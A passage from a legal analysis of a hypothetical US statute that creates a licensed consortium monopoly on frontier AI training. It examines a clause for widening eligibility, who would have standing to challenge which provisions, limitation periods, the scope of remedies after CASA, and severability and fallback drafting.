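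  - (D) the President has certified that the treaty permits the United States to license the developer.
- (2) The regulator must invite public comment, publish its evidence except for classified material, and decide within 180 days of an application.
- (3) Every two years, the regulator must report whether condition (A) holds, even if nobody has applied.
- (4) This clause overrides clause 3. The regulator must apply it however long after enactment an application arrives, even if doing so ends the consortium's monopoly.
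- (5) The regulator must suspend a developer's eligibility if condition (B) or (C) no longer holds.

The clause should easily pass the majority's nondelegation test, since it gives the regulator far more guidance than the "public interest" standard gave the FCC. It also fits Gorsuch's exception for fact-finding, though he might still look for policy choices hidden in the measurements, and condition (A) contains one. If the tests detect only 90% of dangerous abilities, they would still detect at least 95 out of 100 by luck about 6% of the time. A regulator that could repeat the trial ten times would have roughly a 45% chance of at least one pass, so it could strongly influence the result by choosing when to stop. The clause therefore refers to an annual trial. Congress should also specify who builds the sample models, because easy ones would make poor tests look good.

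The tests will become outdated. If the regulator could replace them freely, it could lower the standard whenever it wanted more licensees. Congress could instead borrow the rule in S. 2938 and require a joint resolution for any new list of tests. The slow procedure would then apply to the policy choice of which tests to use, and the regulator would still decide individual applications.

Paragraph (4) deals with the major questions doctrine, because the regulator would not have to rely on "modify" or "waive", and opponents could not easily argue that Congress never expected anyone to end the monopoly. The reports under paragraph (3) would keep the power in regular use. The clause also has the features that Stevens used to distinguish *Field* from *Clinton*: the regulator acts on new facts, has a duty to act, and applies a policy that Congress chose.

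Judges would still decide what the words mean. Suppose the government team breaks into a developer's network and copies 2% of a model's weights before security staff stop it. The developer would say the attempt to steal the weights failed, since nobody can run a model with 2% of them, while the consortium would say it succeeded. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself which reading is better, unless Congress had told the regulator to define a failed attempt. The court would defer much more to the regulator's finding on how many weights the team copied.

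The clause deliberately gives the consortium's council no role. The consortium is the only licensee, so if eligibility depended on the council's consent, the council could keep out competitors. Government scientists run the trials for a similar reason. If the regulator hired a private company to run them, the regulator would have to review the results itself before relying on them.

Condition (D) is the weakest part. It adds the kind of presidential judgment that helped support the satellite decision, but it also lets a president keep every rival out by never signing a certificate. Congress could set a deadline for the president's answer and require written reasons for a refusal, though a court might be reluctant to enforce either against a president on a treaty question. And if the treaty required the council's consent to any new licensee, the president could not honestly certify a developer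 that the council had rejected, which would give the consortium the veto that Congress had kept out of the statute.

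## Who could sue, and what would survive?

Anyone who challenges a statute's constitutionality in federal court must show that the law has harmed them, or soon will, in a way that a ruling could remedy. This requirement, called standing, applies separately to each provision they challenge, so different people would have to challenge different clauses of the example statute.

### Who could challenge which clause?

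The company that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and could not get a licence could challenge clause 3 without proving that it would otherwise have qualified. Justice Kavanaugh repeated in his lead opinion in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about automated phone calls, that when a law treats people unequally, the injury is the barrier itself.

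The same company probably couldn't challenge clause 4, or the power to update the threshold in clause 2. Its run was above the number Congress chose, so it would need a licence even if nobody had lowered the threshold. A better plaintiff would be a company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, which needed no licence until the council voted to lower the threshold to 10^25.

A company prosecuted for training without a licence could also argue in its defence that the law was invalid. Few executives would risk prison to get a hearing, but courts will usually hear a challenge beforehand if the company seriously plans to do what the law forbids and faces a credible threat of punishment. Congress can also limit what a defendant can argue at trial. In *Yakus*, the wartime price case, the meat sellers could argue at their trial that the statute delegated too much power, but not that a particular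 price limit was invalid. They had to protest a price limit within 60 days to the official who set it, with review in a special court.

The consortium would be the most likely challenger after a widening, since a new licensee could take its customers. The 1945 Act on international organisations lets a designated organisation sue in American courts. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station challenge a new competitor's licence, but said that lost income was not in itself a reason to refuse the licence. The consortium could likewise sue over lost business, but to win it would have to show that the regulator had broken the law, perhaps by finding without evidence that a condition had been met. A laboratory that the regulator had turned away could challenge a rival's licence in the same way.

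A state that wanted to challenge a widening would have to show a loss of its own. Missouri could challenge the student loan plan because a loan company the state had created stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. A state that leased land to the consortium for a data centre might make a similar argument if a widening threatened the rent. Its case would be much weaker if it argued only that more developers would make AI more dangerous.

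### Disputes that might never reach a court

Standing rules would make it easier to challenge the council for being too strict than for being too lax. If the council relaxed the safety conditions for the consortium's own laboratories, excluded companies would be no worse off. People who feared an accident would have trouble suing, because courts usually reject suits over injuries that the whole public shares or that depend on a chain of guesses.

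The regulator might also ignore the consortium's violations. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A refusal to use clause 5(a) would be nearly as hard to challenge, since "when it sees fit" gives a judge no standard for deciding when the regulator should act.

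Other cases could end early if the government withdrew the decision being challenged, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic a week after a customer sued.

### The statute or one decision under it?

Suppose the council votes for 10^25 and the regulator publishes that number without inviting public comment. The company planning the smaller run could argue that clause 4 is unconstitutional, or only that the regulator broke the rules on public comment. If it won on public comment, the regulator could invite comment and publish the same number again, whereas after a loss on clause 4 the regulator would need its own reasons for any new number.

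Most challengers would make both arguments. But judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions, as the D.C. Circuit did in the pesticide case, so companies could defeat several thresholds without getting a ruling on clause 4.

### How long do challengers have?

People usually have six years to sue over a federal agency's rule. Before 2024, most appeals courts that had considered the question counted from the day the agency issued the rule, at least for challenges to the rule as a whole. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the clock starts only when the rule injures the plaintiff. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, objected to a 2011 rule that let banks charge shops up to 21 cents, plus a small percentage, for each debit card payment. Counted from the rule's issue, the six years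 had run out before the truck stop opened.

If the AI regulator lowered the threshold in 2030, a laboratory founded in 2039 could challenge that rule as late as 2045. Older companies that had missed their own deadline could support its case.

Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would devastate the functioning of the federal government. Justice Barrett replied for the majority that opponents usually challenge major rules immediately, so later judges can often rely on earlier rulings. She also noted that Congress can start the limitations period when a rule is published, as it has in many other laws.

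An AI statute could give challengers 60 days to sue after each threshold is published. Developers would then know sooner which rules were safe from challenge. A company that missed the deadline could still contest the rule if the regulator tried to punish it, unless Congress barred that defence, as the wartime price law did. The consortium would have no later chance to challenge a widening, because the regulator would never enforce a rival's licence against it. Corner Post, a shop, was in the same position because the fee rule regulated banks.

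Congress can also choose which court hears these challenges. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers could challenge these orders only in the federal trial court in Washington, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. If the example statute did the same, the 2016 Amtrak ruling against self-interested regulators would bind the judges in every such case, and clause 4 would be less likely to survive.

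### Who benefits when a challenger wins?

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court ruled that injunctions against the government generally can't protect people outside the case, except as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If a company in Seattle persuaded a judge that clause 4 was invalid, it could resume training while a competitor in Boston still had to obey the council's threshold.

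Sohoni (2026) lists several ways to get broader relief after *CASA*, including class actions and suits by associations or states. A class action may not suit this industry, because few companies train frontier models and a class must be so large that joining all its members in one suit would be impractical. A trade association could more easily sue on its members' behalf.

The company could also bring its constitutional argument against the rule that published the new threshold. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Kavanaugh argued in *Corner Post* that setting aside a rule cancels it for everyone, but the government has argued that the remedy protects only the plaintiff. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* points out that the Court expressly left this question open in a footnote in *CASA*.

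The consortium would depend on Kavanaugh's reading. If the regulator licensed a rival, the court would have to cancel that licence to help the consortium, because an order not to enforce the decision against the consortium would achieve nothing.

Broad orders are less common but have not disappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the first five months of the second Trump administration, before the ruling, and 16 new ones in the following year. It also describes a concern that after a narrow defeat, the government may not appeal and may keep enforcing its policy against everyone else. An AI regulator could do this by leaving the Seattle company alone, which would prevent the Supreme Court from reviewing clause 4 in that case.

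Temporary orders would matter more here than in most industries. If a judge let a company train while its case continued, and an appeals court later upheld the ban, the company would already have the model. The government would probably ask the appeals court to suspend such an order immediately.

### What would be left of the statute?

When judges find one provision of a law invalid, they must decide whether the rest survives, a question lawyers call severability. *Barr* concerned a 1991 law that banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and a 2015 amendment that exempted calls to collect government debts. Political consultants argued that the exemption favoured debt-collection calls over their own speech. The Court agreed, but it struck down the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

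Under Kavanaugh's opinion, judges should follow a statute's severability clause if it has one. Otherwise, they should presume that the rest of the statute survives, as long as it can still work as a law, and avoid guessing what Congress would have done. The example statute has no severability clause, so the presumption would apply.

| What a court strikes down | What probably remains |
|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Nothing useful, because there is no longer a ban |
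| The power to update in clause 2 | A ban on unlicensed training above 10^26 operations |
| Clause 3 | Licensing open to anyone, or to nobody |
| Clause 4 | A regulator that decides alone |
| Clause 5 | The consortium's monopoly, until Congress changes it |

If a court struck down the power to update the number in clause 2, the ban would still apply because the statute itself sets that number. If Congress had instead required a licence for "frontier training, as the regulator defines it", and a court struck down the power to define it, clause 1 would have nothing to apply to.

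Losing clause 4 would cause a less obvious problem. The regulator could still update the threshold under clause 2, but no other clause mentions safety conditions, so the consortium could argue that the regulator no longer had any power to impose them. A court might infer that power from the licensing requirement in clause 1, but Congress would do better to state it separately.

If a court struck down clause 5, any laboratory licensed under it would lose its eligibility. The laboratory probably wouldn't face penalties for earlier training, since Kavanaugh wrote that nobody should be liable for debt collection calls made while the exemption was in force. Excluded companies would have little reason to challenge clause 5(a), even if Congress had drafted it badly, because winning would remove their only route to eligibility unless Congress passed a new law.

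It is hardest to predict what a court would do with clause 3. If a judge deleted it, clause 1 would still require a licence, but any laboratory could apply. The regulator would have no standards for choosing among applicants, which could create a new nondelegation problem. The judge could instead treat the consortium's eligibility like the exemption in *Barr* and remove it, so that nobody could train. In *Barr* it was easy to tell the rule from the exception, because the ban had been in force for more than 20 years before Congress added the exemption. That would be harder here, because Congress would have passed both together.

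A Congress that created the monopoly for safety would probably prefer a complete ban to licensing without standards. But it also wanted the consortium to build frontier models, and the treaty might require the United States to allow that. Because Kavanaugh's method discourages guessing what Congress would have preferred, a court seems more likely to delete clause 3 and open licensing.

Justice Gorsuch's approach could produce a stranger result. In *Barr*, he would have protected the consultants from the ban itself. Applied to clause 3, that remedy could let the winning laboratory train without a licence or any safety conditions.

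### Can Congress ask judges to repair a law?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill has an unusual severability clause, which begins with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If a court finds part of the Act unconstitutional, the rest stays in force unless that would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. Judges "should amend that portion of the Act so as to reduce major security risks", as far as the Constitution permits, rather than strike it in a way that leaves the Act ineffective.

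Matt Mittelsteadt objected that this came close to saying AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, was also uneasy at first but came to support the clause. He argued that it would let judges carry out Congress's aims, and that Congress could pass another law if it disliked the result. His example was the requirement to buy health insurance, which the Supreme Court upheld as a tax in 2012. If the Court had found that it wasn't a tax, Mowshowitz would have liked judges to be able to turn it into one.

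Mittelsteadt's objection is exaggerated, because the clause allows only amendments that the Constitution permits. But the Constitution probably doesn't permit judges to amend statutes. Kavanaugh explained in *Barr* that courts have little more than a "negative power to disregard" an invalid provision; writing a new one is Congress's job. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the legal system doesn't let judges amend statutes by default and that he might be misunderstanding the issue.

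The instruction about what to keep is easier to defend, since Congress may decide which parts of a law should be struck down together. But to follow it, judges would still have to predict what makes AI safer. After striking clause 3, for example, they would have to decide whether a world without the consortium's models was less dangerous than one with several licensed laboratories.

Judges can sometimes repair a law by deleting words. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court struck the provision that made the federal sentencing guidelines binding, leaving them advisory. Congress could allow the same repair to clause 4 by splitting it into two sentences, one requiring the regulator to consider the council's decisions and another requiring it to follow them. A court could then strike the second and leave the first.

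### Writing the fallback in advance

Congress can also write a fallback into a law in case a court strikes down part of it. A 1985 law on budget deficits gave the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress can remove, a role in ordering spending cuts. If a court rejected that role, Congress would vote on the cuts instead. The Supreme Court rejected the Comptroller General's role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the fallback took effect, so the Court didn't have to devise a replacement.

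The example statute could include fallbacks such as these:

- (1) If a court invalidates the power to update the threshold, the threshold is 10^26 operations. If it invalidates only one update, the previous valid threshold applies.
- (2) If the council's decisions cannot bind the regulator, the regulator must set thresholds and safety conditions itself, after considering the council's advice.
- (3) If clause 3 is invalid, nobody may hold a licence for one year. After that, any developer that meets the conditions listed in clause 5(b) is eligible.
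- (4) If clause 5(b) is invalid, clause 5(c) applies.

The *FRONTIER Act* already has the elements of a default threshold. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and lets an official raise it but not lower it, using listed criteria such as advances in efficiency. If a court struck down the power to raise it, the 10^26 threshold would remain. It would cover more models than the official thought necessary, but developers would still know which models were covered.

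A default of 10^26 in the example statute would have the opposite weakness. Most updates would lower the threshold, so returning to the original number could exempt dangerous models from the ban. Congress could reduce that risk by scheduling lower fallback thresholds in the statute, such as 5 × 10^25 after two years and 2 × 10^25 after four.

The fallback for clause 3 would also affect who sued. If a victory opened licensing immediately, every excluded laboratory would have a reason to challenge the monopoly. If a victory instead led to a year without any licences, the laboratories would have less reason to sue, although Kavanaugh observed in *Barr* that people often still sue when a competitor gets lighter regulation. In that case, a successful challenge would force the consortium to stop training too.
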